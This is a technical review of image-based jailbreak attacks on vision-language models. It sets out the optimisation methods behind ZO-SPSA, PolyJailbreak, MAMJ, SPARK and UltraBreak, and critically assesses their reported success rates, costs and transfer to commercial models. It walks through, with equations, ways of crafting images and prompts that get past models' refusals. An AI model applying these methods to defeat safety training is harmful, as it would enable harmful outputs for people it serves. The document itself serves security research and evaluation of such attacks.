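The researchers also attacked GPT-4o, using a text prompt from an earlier jailbreak. That prompt alone had an ASR of 30%. Adding an ordinary picture lowered it to 18%, and optimising the picture raised it to 69%. This is 51 points higher than with the ordinary picture and 39 points higher than with the prompt alone. The researchers used logit bias to get the probabilities but switched it off before collecting the answers they scored.

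With h = 0.0001, the test step changes each value in a patch by about 0.000002, which is far too small to be stored in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Either the attack on GPT-4o used much larger steps or a more precise file format, or the differences between scores came from randomness in the service.

All the open models in these tests date from 2023, and most have 7 billion parameters. Their developers had done little to train them to refuse requests that come with images. The high success rates show that the method can work on a weakly defended model whose probabilities are available, but they provide little evidence about how well it would work on current commercial models.

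### ZO-SPSA and the sign step

ZO-SPSA changes all the pixels of its universal image at once. The second half of its name stands for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, a method from the 1980s and 1990s. Guan and colleagues draw a list Δ of d independent Gaussian numbers and score the images x + hΔ and x − hΔ. They then divide by each entry of Δ, where the two-point estimator multiplies:

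$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x+h\Delta)-f(x-h\Delta)}{2h\,\Delta_i} \approx g_i + \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} g_j\Delta_j}{\Delta_i}$$

The first term on the right is the slope the attacker wants, and the second is noise. If every entry of Δ were +1 or −1, dividing and multiplying would give the same result. But Gaussian numbers are often close to zero, and dividing by them produces very large values. The noise term is one Gaussian number divided by another, which follows a Cauchy distribution. This distribution has no mean, so the average would not converge, even over a million estimates.

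ZO-SPSA avoids the problem because it uses only the sign of each estimate:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i), \qquad \mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i) = \mathrm{sign}\big(f(x+h\Delta)-f(x-h\Delta)\big)\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\Delta_i)$$

Dividing by a tiny number changes the size of a result but not its sign, so every colour value moves by the same amount α. In effect, the attacker draws a random pattern of pluses and minuses, checks which of two opposite changes gives the lower loss, and moves the whole image in that direction.

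The sign step doesn't remove the cost of dimension. Suppose all 150,528 slopes are equally steep. The chance that a given colour value moves in the right direction is then

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt d} \approx 50.08\%$$

On average, a step moves about 75,390 values the right way and 75,140 the wrong way. A step with every sign correct would lower the loss about 600 times as much. Guan and colleagues ran ZO-SPSA for 50,000 iterations and the white-box attack for 5,000. By this idealised estimate, the 50,000 iterations would lower the loss only as much as about 80 steps with every sign correct. They also describe the budget as 50,000 forward passes, which would allow only 25,000 steps at two queries each.

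### ZO-SPSA's results

Guan and colleagues optimised images using 66 examples from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, and tested them on 100 others. When pixel changes were unlimited, human reviewers found an ASR of 83% on InstructBLIP, 73% on LLaVA and 60% on MiniGPT-4. Optimising an image took 10 to 30 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They presented the work in March 2026, but all three models date from 2023 and use language models with 13 billion parameters.

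These figures are success rates, not uplifts. In another test, on the 40 instructions that Qi and colleagues used, the uplift varied widely. Without a pixel limit, the ASR for identity attacks rose from 5% to 80% on InstructBLIP and from 12.2% to 70% on LLaVA. With a limit of 16/255, the ASR for hostility to humanity on LLaVA rose only from 44.0% to 44.4%.

ZO-SPSA can be compared with Qi and colleagues' white-box attack on MiniGPT-4 because both were tested with the same instructions. Across four categories and four pixel limits, ZO-SPSA had a higher ASR in 4 of 16 cases, a lower ASR in 10 and the same ASR in 2, and its average was about 2 points lower. However, Guan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers to their own attack and took the white-box figures from the original paper, where people were the judges. The two papers also report identical MiniGPT-4 results for ordinary pictures,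 so the uplift on that model probably mixes two judges as well.

ZO-SPSA used 24% to 52% less memory than the white-box attack but took six to eight times as long. On MiniGPT-4, it took 55 hours, compared with 9 for the white-box attack.

It is less clear how much the search contributed. The loss fluctuated within a range and never declined steadily. Guan and colleagues also measured how often a model continued harmless-looking and provocative text snippets with something toxic. In one series, apparently on MiniGPT-4, the share of toxic continuations was 39.7% after 5,000 iterations, 54.0% after 10,000, 36.0% after 30,000 and 47.2% after 40,000. With a clean image, it was 34.8%.

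If the optimisation were working steadily, more iterations should help. The 54.0% also nearly matches the paper's main result for MiniGPT-4 without a pixel limit, and the separate scores for threats and profanity nearly match too. The main result may therefore come from the best of several versions of the image, which would exaggerate the effect.

When the signs are nearly random, each colour value also drifts almost at random, so the final image contains a lot of noise whether or not the search has made progress. Comparing it with a clean image can't separate the effect of the search from the effect of the noise. Zer0-Jack's tests suggest that noise alone doesn't jailbreak these kinds of models, but those tests used different requests and, for LLaVA, a different version. A fair control would be an image with equally strong random noise, tested on the same requests.

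### When the model returns only text

An attacker who cannot see the target model's output probabilities can instead ask the model to compare two images. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, tested this with misperception attacks, which aim to make a model miss the object in a photograph. Their search recolours a random square, shows the model the old and new images, and asks which is less likely to contain the object. If the model picks the new image, the search continues from that image.

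Asking for a confidence score from 1 to 100 didn't work, because the model nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, and small improvements didn't change the score. Comparisons were much more informative. The table shows the success rate on 57 photographs with up to 1,000 queries each and a pixel limit of 32/255.

| Model | Text comparisons (%) | Log probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3 | 93.0 |
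| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 26.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 28.1 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8 | 87.7 |

Probabilities gave better results than text comparisons on five of the six models. Text comparisons also worked on models that returned no probabilities, succeeding 35.1% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 26.3% on Claude Opus 4. Larger models within a family were easier to attack this way, probably because they are better at spotting small differences. The smallest Qwen model always chose the first image, even when the researchers swapped the order.

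These results don't carry over directly to image jailbreaks. The researchers' jailbreaks changed only text, and a model can refuse to say which input is more likely to produce a harmful answer, as GPT-4o mini consistently did.

Noheria and Yao (2026), in *Jailbreaks on Vision Language Model via Multimodal Reasoning*, use text feedback for an actual jailbreak and make larger edits to the image. They build on ReAct, a prompting method in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions. The target model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, looks for anything in the picture that would break safety rules and gives its type and coordinates. The attacker's software then edits only that area, blurring violence and hate symbols, applying a frequency filter to nudity, and recolouring weapons and other objects while keeping their shape. The process repeats up to five times, stopping early if the model no longer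 flags the picture. A similar loop rewrites the typed request.

The feedback therefore measures only whether the picture looks unsafe, so an edit can pass that check without making a harmful answer more likely. Noheria and Yao tested the image edits and the rewriting separately. The table shows the ASR on 265 harmful requests from the SPA-VL dataset and on VLGuard's 442 unsafe images.

| Attack | SPA-VL, harmful requests (%) | VLGuard, unsafe images (%) |
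|---|---|---|
| Original image and text | 10.57 | 33.94 |
| Image edits only | 13.96 | 32.58 |
| Rewritten text only | 49.81 | 52.49 |
| Both | 52.08 | 49.77 |

Editing only the image produced nine more successes on SPA-VL and six fewer on VLGuard. Rewriting the text accounts for almost all of the gain. Noheria and Yao report a clearer benefit when they compare edited images with their originals, but it is barely visible in the overall results. Blurring or recolouring an object may also remove information the model needs to answer.

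The judging was lenient as well. A model scored how confident it was that each answer was safe and how confident it was that the answer was unsafe, and the attack counted as successful unless the safe score was more than 10 points higher than the unsafe score. Under this rule, 7.35% of answers to VLGuard's harmless image-question pairs counted as successes. A rewritten request can also be milder than the original, so an answer rated unsafe may not give the attacker what they first wanted.

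Noheria and Yao set Gemini's adjustable safety filters to block nothing, leaving only the model's own refusals and any protection that users cannot turn off. They recommend further tests with stricter filter settings.

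## How can an attacker learn a reusable function that produces attack images?

Zer0-Jack searches for a new image for every request and reuses nothing that earlier searches revealed about the target. An attacker who expects to send many requests can instead train a function that produces an attack image for any of them. Researchers call this amortisation because it spreads the work of training over all later uses.

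### When training pays for itself

Let C be the cost of training, c₁ the cost of a fresh search for one request, and c₂ the cost of running the trained function on one request. Training pays for itself after n* requests, where

$$n^{*} = \frac{C}{c_1 - c_2}$$

Cui and colleagues made this calculation for MAMJ. They compared it with the method that Wang, Li and colleagues proposed in *IDEATOR* (2025), which revises its attacks without any training. They expressed all costs in tokens, counting the computation for one generated picture as about 700,000. In their tests, IDEATOR makes three attempts per request and costs 2.13 million tokens, while MAMJ makes two and costs 1.42 million. Training MAMJ costs 6.34 billion, so

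$$n^{*} = \frac{6.34 \times 10^{9}}{0.713 \times 10^{6}} \approx 8{,}900$$

Training used 8,772 pictures, and each later request saves one, so the savings offset the pictures used in training after 8,772 requests. Pictures account for about 97% of the training cost, so counting the full cost gives almost the same answer.

Running MM-SafetyBench once against one model takes 1,680 requests, far fewer than the 8,900 MAMJ needs to break even. At that scale, MAMJ would cost about 2.4 times as much as IDEATOR with training included. For the same money, IDEATOR could make seven attempts per request instead of three. Cui and colleagues report an overall saving of 8.1%, but they spread the training cost over 11,760 requests, or seven runs of the benchmark against different models and defences. MAMJ compares better if the attacker counts only successes, because it succeeds more often. On GPT-4o, it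 would then break even after about 3,700 successful answers.

### Three designs

*PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025; a different team from IDEATOR's) trains a small network to choose from a list of ready-made strategies. MAMJ, published in August 2026, trains a large language model to write instructions for an image generator. SPARK, introduced in *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, November 2026), produces pixel changes directly. SPARK is a misperception attack, so its results are not evidence about refusals.

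| | PolyJailbreak | MAMJ | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A request, a profile of the target and the state of the search | A request and a written strategy | A photograph and the picture it should be mistaken for |
| Output | A choice of strategies and their settings | An image description and accompanying text | Pixel changes of at most 16/255 |
| Feedback | A judge's verdict on the target's answer, plus other rewards | A judge's score for the target's answer | Resemblance inside three open vision encoders |
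| Training data | Attempts at the 400 test requests | 1,072 separate requests | 50,400 pairs of photographs |

### PolyJailbreak

PolyJailbreak's list covers text changes, image changes and persuasion styles. The image strategies include generating a picture that fits or contradicts the text, hiding writing in a picture, adding noise and shuffling blocks. Before the first attempt, the attacker asks the target about its safety rules and collects public information about it. The network then picks one strategy of each kind and decides whether to refine the last text, vary it or start again. It also sets continuous parameters that control how the system carries out each strategy. Other models generate the text and picture.

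The learning method, soft actor-critic, uses two kinds of network. The critics predict how much reward each choice will bring, and the actor shifts towards choices with high predicted reward while keeping some variety. The reward combines the judge's verdict and harm score with penalties for refusals and extra steps. It also adds points for varied text and images, and for similarity to a prepared reference answer. This similarity term is ambiguous because the written description compares the reference with the target's answer, but the pseudocode passes in the attacker's own text.

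PolyJailbreak is only partly reusable. It makes up to 15 attempts at each request and clears its record of them before the next request, so only the network's weights can retain what it learns. Wang and colleagues also trained it on the same requests they used to measure its success. The table compares it with the unaltered requests and with FlipAttack, an older text-only method that disguises a request by reversing its text.

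| Model | Unaltered request (%) | FlipAttack, text only (%) | PolyJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 22.75 | 13.25 | 98.50 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.25 | 24.50 | 97.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.50 | 17.50 | 80.00 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 18.05 | 53.50 | 75.94 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 90.75 | 97.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.50 | 90.50 | 86.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.00 | 96.50 | 97.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.50 | 46.00 | 34.50 |

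PolyJailbreak does about as well as reversed text on the four commercial models overall, though it does worse on two of them. It clearly does better on the open models, which often fail to decode reversed text.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the learned choices with random ones and with an evolutionary search, leaving everything else the same. After five attempts on harder models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude, the learned choices scored 19.25 points higher than random ones and 10.75 points higher than the evolutionary search. The advantage is real, but the researchers note how well the simpler searches did and credit the list of strategies for it. At least 84 different combinations worked on every model, so a random choice often finds one.

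### Why the reward can disappear

MAMJ's attacking model is trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same request, and the judge scores the target's answers. A policy-gradient update then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, as when the target refuses them all, the model learns nothing from that request.

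*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) analyses this problem for models that learn to reason. If each of G independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With four attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 88% when the success rate p is 50%, but 34% when p is 10%. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems a model almost never solves. In that paper, the learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is about 25 times weaker at 1% than at 50%. The paper's remedy is to give the model the beginning of a correct solution so that some of its attempts succeed.

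An attacker facing a model that always refuses has no successful attack to start from. MAMJ's graded scores help a little. The method also divides each score's difference from the group average by the spread of the group's scores, so a group scoring 1, 1, 1 and 2 produces the same update as one scoring 1, 1, 1 and 5. This lets the attacker learn from tiny improvements, but it also magnifies arbitrary differences in the judge's scoring. If all four responses are flat refusals, they all score 1 and the attacker learns nothing.

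### How MAMJ learns from failures

MAMJ therefore begins by revising the attacking model's strategy, a set of written instructions, while keeping the model's weights fixed. Another model reads each failed attempt and writes a diagnosis. A diagnosis can identify a fault even when every attempt has scored zero, so this stage doesn't depend on differences in reward. A second step combines the diagnoses and rewrites the strategy. MAMJ keeps the new version only if it beats the old one on the same few requests.

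The second stage keeps the best strategy and trains the attacking model's weights with GRPO. During training, the attacking model handles only text and never sees the images it requests. The image generator stays fixed. Cui and colleagues found that most failed attempts were refusals rather than badly drawn images, so they expected little benefit from training the generator, though they did not test this.

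They did test each stage separately on GPT-4o.

| Version of MAMJ | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Generic strategy, untrained weights | 35.4 |
| Generic strategy, trained weights | 63.2 |
| Improved strategy, untrained weights | 68.7 |
| Improved strategy, trained weights | 82.0 |

Rewriting the instructions raised success by 33 points and took only about 12% of the total training cost. Training the weights added another 13 points but cost seven times as much. An attacker who only rewrote the instructions would still do better than IDEATOR and would break even with it on cost after about 1,100 requests.

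MAMJ's results also depend on how it combines feedback. The first stage reached only 56.4% when it revised the strategy after each failure, and 62.8% when it considered the failures together but skipped the individual diagnoses. The second stage reached 82.0% when it compared each attempt with others at the same request. This fell to 76.8% when the average covered a batch of different requests, and to 72.4% with a running average over all of training. With those broader averages, four equal failures do produce an update, but it discourages all four by the same amount, so it doesn't show which to prefer.

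### MAMJ's results

Cui and colleagues ran their main test on MM-SafetyBench and gave every method the same attacking model and image generator. VisCo is another method that revises its attack for each request. The last column is for ByteDance's model.

| Method | Attempts | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini-3-Pro-Preview (%) | Seed 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own images | 1 | 10.06 | 3.69 | 9.46 |
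| FigStep | 1 | 14.40 | 14.40 | 22.50 |
| VisCo | 4 | 54.23 | 47.98 | 55.77 |
| IDEATOR | 3 | 61.85 | 56.67 | 62.92 |
| MAMJ | 2 | 82.02 | 79.29 | 83.04 |

MAMJ leads IDEATOR by 20 to 23 points with fewer attempts. The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures for MAMJ than the table does (81.0%, 78.9% and 82.3%), but a higher maximum lead (24.1 points rather than 22.6). These differences are too small to affect the conclusion. The abstract may contain results from an earlier version, since the paper also describes the strategy search as a beam search in one place and says it isn't one in another.

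The FigStep results contain a more obvious mistake. The rates for GPT-4o and Gemini are identical to two decimal places in all 13 categories, which would not happen by chance with two different models. The Gemini row is probably the wrong one, because a second judge's scores for FigStep on GPT-4o are close to those in the GPT-4o row. The comparison between MAMJ and IDEATOR doesn't depend on the FigStep results.

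MAMJ's lead over IDEATOR varies greatly by subject. On GPT-4o, MAMJ had 339 more successes, 179 of them in four categories that make up a third of the benchmark: legal opinions, financial advice, health advice and government decisions. For government decisions, IDEATOR succeeded 27% of the time and MAMJ 85%, but for illegal activity IDEATOR was slightly ahead, at 90% to 88%. Unlicensed advice breaks the usage policy that the judge applied, but it is less dangerous than most of what people fear from jailbreaks.

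Cui and colleagues trained MAMJ only against GPT-4o, but it also succeeded on Gemini and Seed, so the attacker had learned more than GPT-4o's peculiarities. Some of that success may come from adapting during the test, which allowed two rounds with each new model and let the second attempt draw on the first answer. Without further training, MAMJ also reached 87.8% success on GPT-4o with 500 requests from another benchmark, compared with 79.0% for IDEATOR. Four defences lowered MAMJ's success on GPT-4o but did not stop the attack.

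### Adapting without training

IDEATOR needs no training data and can start on a new target immediately. In the original tests, Wang and colleagues used an open model, MiniGPT-4, to attack another copy of itself with 100 harmful requests. They ran up to seven separate attacks on each request, with up to three rounds in each. The attacking model used the target's answers to revise its next attempt within an attack, but each new attack started from scratch. Human reviewers counted an answer as a success only if its content was harmful, relevant and usable. Without any attack, the success rate was 35%.

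| Rounds in each line | 1 line (%) | 3 lines (%) | 5 lines (%) | 7 lines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 64 | 78 | 85 |
| 2 | 55 | 76 | 87 | 92 |
| 3 | 68 | 80 | 90 | 94 |

The full attack succeeded on 94 requests, after an average of 5.34 queries. Most of the gain seems to come from repeated attempts, and little from the feedback. Three rounds in one line succeeded on 68% of requests, four requests more than the 64% from three separate attempts without feedback. Seven separate attempts reached 85%, more than the 80% from three lines of three rounds, even though those lines allow nine attempts.

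In their comparison with MAMJ, Cui and colleagues gave IDEATOR three attempts per request, apparently in a single line, whereas its designers allowed 21. On MiniGPT-4, increasing the attempts from three to 21 is enough to raise IDEATOR's success rate from 68% to 94%. MAMJ is clearly better per attempt, but its 20-point lead on GPT-4o might shrink considerably if both methods had the same total budget, including training.

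An attacker can also save and reuse the image and text pairs that IDEATOR produces. Pairs made on MiniGPT-4 succeeded 82% of the time on LLaVA, 88% on InstructBLIP and 75% on Chameleon, a Meta model with a different design. But each pair covers only the request it was made for, while MAMJ can accept new requests.

### What did the attacker learn?

MAMJ changes the picture and the text together, and none of its ablations tests one without the other. Its success rate therefore doesn't show whether the attacker learned to request more effective pictures or mainly to write more persuasive text. PolyJailbreak's results hint that text may contribute more. Its text alone averaged 58.6% success across the eight models, compared with 21.1% for its images with the original request and 83.3% for both together.

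An attacker can also reuse memory across attacks without changing the image. In *Every Picture Tells a Dangerous Story* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker uses ordinary photographs and trains no weights. It records which objects, harmful goals and strategies have worked together, and consults that record for each new photograph. With up to 20 rounds per photograph, Qwen3-VL-Plus gave an unsafe answer for 71.48% of 5,000 photographs. This figure isn't comparable with MAMJ's, because the attacker chooses a goal to suit each photograph, which is easier than fulfilling a fixed request. As the record grew, attacks succeeded more often and in fewer rounds, as one would expect if the memory helped. If an attacker can accumulate this much reusable knowledge about wording alone, much of the effect of MAMJ's written strategy may come from wording too.

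The judge is another possible explanation, since its scores determine MAMJ's reward. Under the judge's instructions, an answer can score 4, which counts as success, if it contains prohibited content without directly fulfilling the request. Training therefore rewards the attacker for steering the target towards something the policy forbids, even if the user didn't ask for it. The check with Seed 2.0 as judge used the same instructions. The two judges agreed closely, which shows that they apply the rule alike, but not that the answers would help someone with a harmful aim. A human review of the answers, like the one in the IDEATOR study, would help to settle this.

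Training may also lead the attacker to rely on fewer kinds of attack, as the variety of MAMJ's outputs fell steadily while its reward rose. *VERA-V* (2025) instead learns a probability distribution over pairs of text and image prompts. The reasoning is that a model's weaknesses form regions of possible inputs, which a search for a single best input would miss.

### SPARK: learning where to start

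PolyJailbreak and MAMJ leave the drawing of new pictures to an image generator. SPARK is a network of only 9.8 million parameters that computes the pixel changes itself. Its aim is to make a model describe one photograph as if it were another. It starts with random noise and improves it in four passes through the same network:

$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + G\big(x, z, \tanh h^{(k)}, k\big), \qquad \delta^{(k+1)} = \varepsilon \tanh h^{(k+1)}$$

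Here x is the original photograph, z is the other picture's representation from three open vision encoders, G is the network, and δ is the pixel change. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel can change by more than ε.

SPARK learns from how closely the encoders' representations of the altered photograph match those of the other picture. This similarity changes smoothly, so even a poor attempt shows which way to improve, and the reward doesn't vanish. Measuring it also requires no queries to the target. But an encoder's output contains no information about whether the language model will refuse, so the same signal could not train a jailbreak.

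The attacker can use SPARK's output directly or refine each image with a slower method that follows gradients through the encoders. Shahgir and colleagues tested both options, using PRAFAttack as the slower method. An attack counted as a success if the target model's one-sentence description of the attack image was similar enough to its description of the other picture. The table shows average success on six open models.

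| Method | Familiar kinds of image (%) | Unfamiliar kinds (%) | Another dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK alone | 53.4 | 40.8 | 19.9 |
| PRAFAttack from random noise, 300 steps | 61.6 | 58.8 | 43.0 |
| PRAFAttack from SPARK's output, 300 steps | 69.0 | 66.6 | 52.0 |

SPARK alone takes less than 1% of the computation of a 300-step attack, but its success rate falls sharply on images unlike those it trained on. The benefit of starting an attack from SPARK's output is much more consistent, at 7 to 9 points in every column. On images similar to the training images, 50 steps from SPARK's output reached 63.4% success, slightly more than 300 steps from random noise.

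Starting from SPARK's output helps less when the slower attack is already strong. With a version of PRAFAttack that uses five encoders, it raised success by 3.7 points on the open models for familiar kinds of image. On three current commercial models, it raised success by 4.4 points on average, from 31.9% to 36.8% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 69.1% to 72.1% on Claude Opus 5.5 and from 45.5% to 50.7% on Gemini 4 Argon.

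A reusable function is most useful when the search it shortens takes a lot of compute. Shahgir and colleagues estimate that with the five-encoder attack, SPARK saves as much compute as its training used after about 22,000 images, because it removes 200 of 300 compute-heavy steps per image. The three-encoder attack uses so much less compute that, by the same arithmetic, the figure would be about 278,000 images, even though SPARK saves 250 steps per image there.

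SPARK also has to be trained for the pixel limit that the attacker will use. Shrinking the changes from a network trained at 16/255 to fit a limit of 8/255 gave a success rate of at most 5.3%, compared with 22.1% for a network trained at 8/255. Giving each of the four passes its own weights enlarged the network to 39.1 million parameters and improved the match on the three encoders, both in training and on new images. But success on the target models fell from 53.4% to 50.8%, probably because the larger network had learned details specific to those encoders.

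## Can an image change learned on open models work on a closed one?

An attacker who prepares an image on an open model can compute exact gradients, test as often as their hardware allows and send nothing to the closed target until the image is ready, so the target's provider never sees the failed attempts. This helps only if the finished image also works on the closed model. SPARK's pixel changes did transfer to commercial models, but they altered the models' descriptions rather than their refusals. For jailbreak images, the first large study found almost no transfer.

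### What the two models have to share

Two models can give identical answers and still represent information differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, work through a simple case. A model turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and computes its output by weighting them with w:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

A second model holds the same numbers in a rotated form, Q⁻¹φ(x), and uses the weights Qᵀw. The rotations cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and an attack that changes x does equal damage to both. If the attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal numbers, the first model's output moves by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. When Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging change for the first model, the ratio of the second effect to the first is the cosine between two unrelated directions.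 As with random pixel changes and the gradient, this cosine is tiny on average, with a size here of about √(2/(πH)), or about 1.2% when H = 4,096. Half the time, the effect on the second model goes in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a language model much like a change to its internal numbers. The language model learned from text, and the projector feeds it vectors unlike those of typed words. They tested this on 16 open vision-language models. Text strings optimised on two models at a time worked on the other 14 from 0% to 100% of the time, with some sign of better results where the models shared a language model. Images transferred only between models whose projected image vectors had a similar geometry.

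The analogy has a limit, because two models that receive the same picture share an input. A word in the picture that both models can read can affect both. The argument applies best to pixel patterns that exploit internal representations specific to one model, and an unrestricted gradient search does not exclude such patterns.

### More than 40 models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They adjusted each image for 50,000 steps to make harmful answers to a set of requests more probable. Claude 3 Opus then rated how harmful and useful the models' answers to new requests were.

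The researchers attacked 30 of the models one at a time. These models differed in vision encoder, language model and whether the language model had received safety training. The researchers also varied the starting image and used three sets of requests and answers, the largest with 48,000 training pairs.

Every image jailbroke the model it was made on in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. None worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model. The researchers then optimised single images against groups of eight models. One image could jailbreak all eight about as quickly as it could jailbreak one, but it still failed on every model outside the group.

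Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that transfer fails because there are so many possible images. A 20-token string from a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible values, while a 512 × 512 image has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. With that many options, the search can find an image that jailbreaks eight models at once without exploiting anything they have in common with a ninth. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, restricting the search should improve transfer.

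Schaeffer and colleagues' results conflicted with an earlier 2024 report by Niu and colleagues that image jailbreaks transferred between open models. Schaeffer's team points out that Niu's team counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense. Niu's team also gave no success rates for ordinary images. When Schaeffer's team sent one of the published example requests to the same model without an image, it gave almost the same harmful answer.

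### Where transfer did appear

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how similar two models must be for an image to work on both. They used four models that began with the same encoder, language model and random projector weights, and differed only in that three were trained on extra datasets. An image made on the model without the extra data raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made on.

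Further training on the same data also weakened the effect. The researchers made an image on a model trained for one pass through its data, then tested it on later versions of that model. After three passes, the model's score with the image was about 40%, close to the 30% it had without an attack.

One small difference in training blocked transfer completely. Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. An image made on a model trained jointly from the start had no effect on an otherwise identical model whose projector was trained alone first. This suggests that the connection between encoder and language model strongly affects transfer, as Gupta and colleagues' argument would predict.

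An attacker who has many models closely related to the target can do much better. Images made using eight such models brought most targets close to the maximum score, though they still failed on the model whose projector had been trained first. Someone attacking a company's lightly modified copy of a public model might have such related models, but outsiders have none for GPT-6 Astra.

### How UltraBreak restricts the search

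UltraBreak restricts the search in roughly the way that Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation calls for. Cui, Li and colleagues made its universal image on a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, with 50 example requests. At every step, the software rotates the image slightly, resizes it and places it somewhere at random on a blank background. If R is this random change and θ the image, the attacker solves

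$$\min_\theta \sum_{(q,\,y^*)} \mathbb{E}_R\big[L(R(\theta), q, y^*)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\theta)$$

where L measures how far the surrogate's output is from a chosen answer y* to the request q. A pattern that works only when each pixel falls on a particular spot in the encoder's grid gets a poor average over R, so the search favours larger shapes that still work after the image moves.

The second term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

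$$\mathrm{TV}(\theta) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(\theta_{i+1,j}-\theta_{i,j})^2 + (\theta_{i,j+1}-\theta_{i,j})^2}$$

The smoothness penalty is small for smooth areas and large for speckled noise. The software also rescales the pixel values so that the image relies less on extreme ones. Without any of these restrictions, the finished image looks like shapeless noise. Random movement produces marks that resemble writing, and the smoothness penalty makes them clearer. Cui, Li and colleagues think these marks transfer because developers train most vision-language models to read text in pictures.

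These restrictions make the search harder, so UltraBreak also relaxes its goal. The usual objective gives credit only for the exact next word of the chosen answer. If that word is "begin", a model that prefers "start" gets no more credit than one that prefers "banana". UltraBreak instead represents words as vectors, called embeddings, in which words with similar meanings tend to lie close together. At position t, it averages the embeddings of all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities, to get μ_t. The loss is

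$$L = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\mu_t,\ \sum_{j\ge t} w_{tj}\,e_j\Big)\Big]$$

where e_j is the embedding of the j-th word of the chosen answer, with a little random noise added, and T is the answer's length. The weights w_tj let the model earn credit for words that come later in the answer. They adapt during the search to favour the words closest to what the model is about to write, because spreading credit evenly over all later words can reward irrelevant text.

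### What each part contributes

Cui, Li and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and tested each version on 315 SafeBench requests. The last column averages the results on four open models that the search did not use.

| Version | Surrogate (%) | Four other models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded request, no image | 15.87 | 40.79 |
| Image made without the restrictions | 89.84 | 51.99 |
| Restrictions, but exact-word loss | 72.38 | 55.80 |
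| Restrictions and meaning-based loss, but no adaptive weights | 68.25 | 57.54 |
| Full UltraBreak | 81.59 | 71.83 |

The unrestricted image performed best of the four on the surrogate but worst on other models, which is consistent with overfitting to the surrogate. The restrictions and the meaning-based loss helped much more together than either did alone. The benefit of the smoothness penalty is the least certain. In a separate test on two models, removing it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on one from 72.7% to 61.3% but raised it on the other from 66.0% to 70.5%.

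Adding the full image to the reworded request raises the ASR by 31 points on average, but the effect varies widely between models. On LLaVA-1.6, the reworded request succeeded 92.1% of the time without the image and 88.3% with it, so the image did not help. On GLM-4.1V, the ASR was 46.0% for the plain request, 7.6% for the reworded request and 66.0% for the reworded request with the image. The image therefore added 58 points to the reworded request, but the full attack gained only 20 points over the plain request.

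The same ablation on AdvBench supports a real effect from the image. The full attack averaged 57.6%, while the text alone averaged about 26%. The row for the version without adaptive weights contains an error, because two of its figures are identical to those for SafeBench and don't correspond to any whole number of AdvBench's 520 requests.

### From open models to commercial ones

The next table compares UltraBreak with unaltered requests. The first three rows are averages over five open models other than the surrogate.

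| Target | Unaltered request (%) | UltraBreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, SafeBench | 40.57 | 71.05 |
| Open models, AdvBench | 5.96 | 52.19 |
| Open models, MM-SafetyBench | 35.10 | 58.50 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.00 | 38.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.00 | 42.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.00 | 16.00 |
| GPT-5 | 24.00 | 26.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.00 | 20.00 |

On the three small commercial models, the average attack success rate rose from 20% to 32.26%. The percentages fit a test of about 50 requests per model, so each model had five to seven extra successes. Each gain could be luck, though the rate rose on all three models. The researchers had removed the most harmful requests from this test, so the results may not apply to them. The attack succeeded about one more time on GPT-5 and about five fewer times on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

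Cui, Li and colleagues blame the difference in size between the surrogate and these larger models. Within the Qwen family, UltraBreak generally transferred better from a larger surrogate and to smaller targets. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had newer safety training, and the experiments can't separate its effect from that of size.

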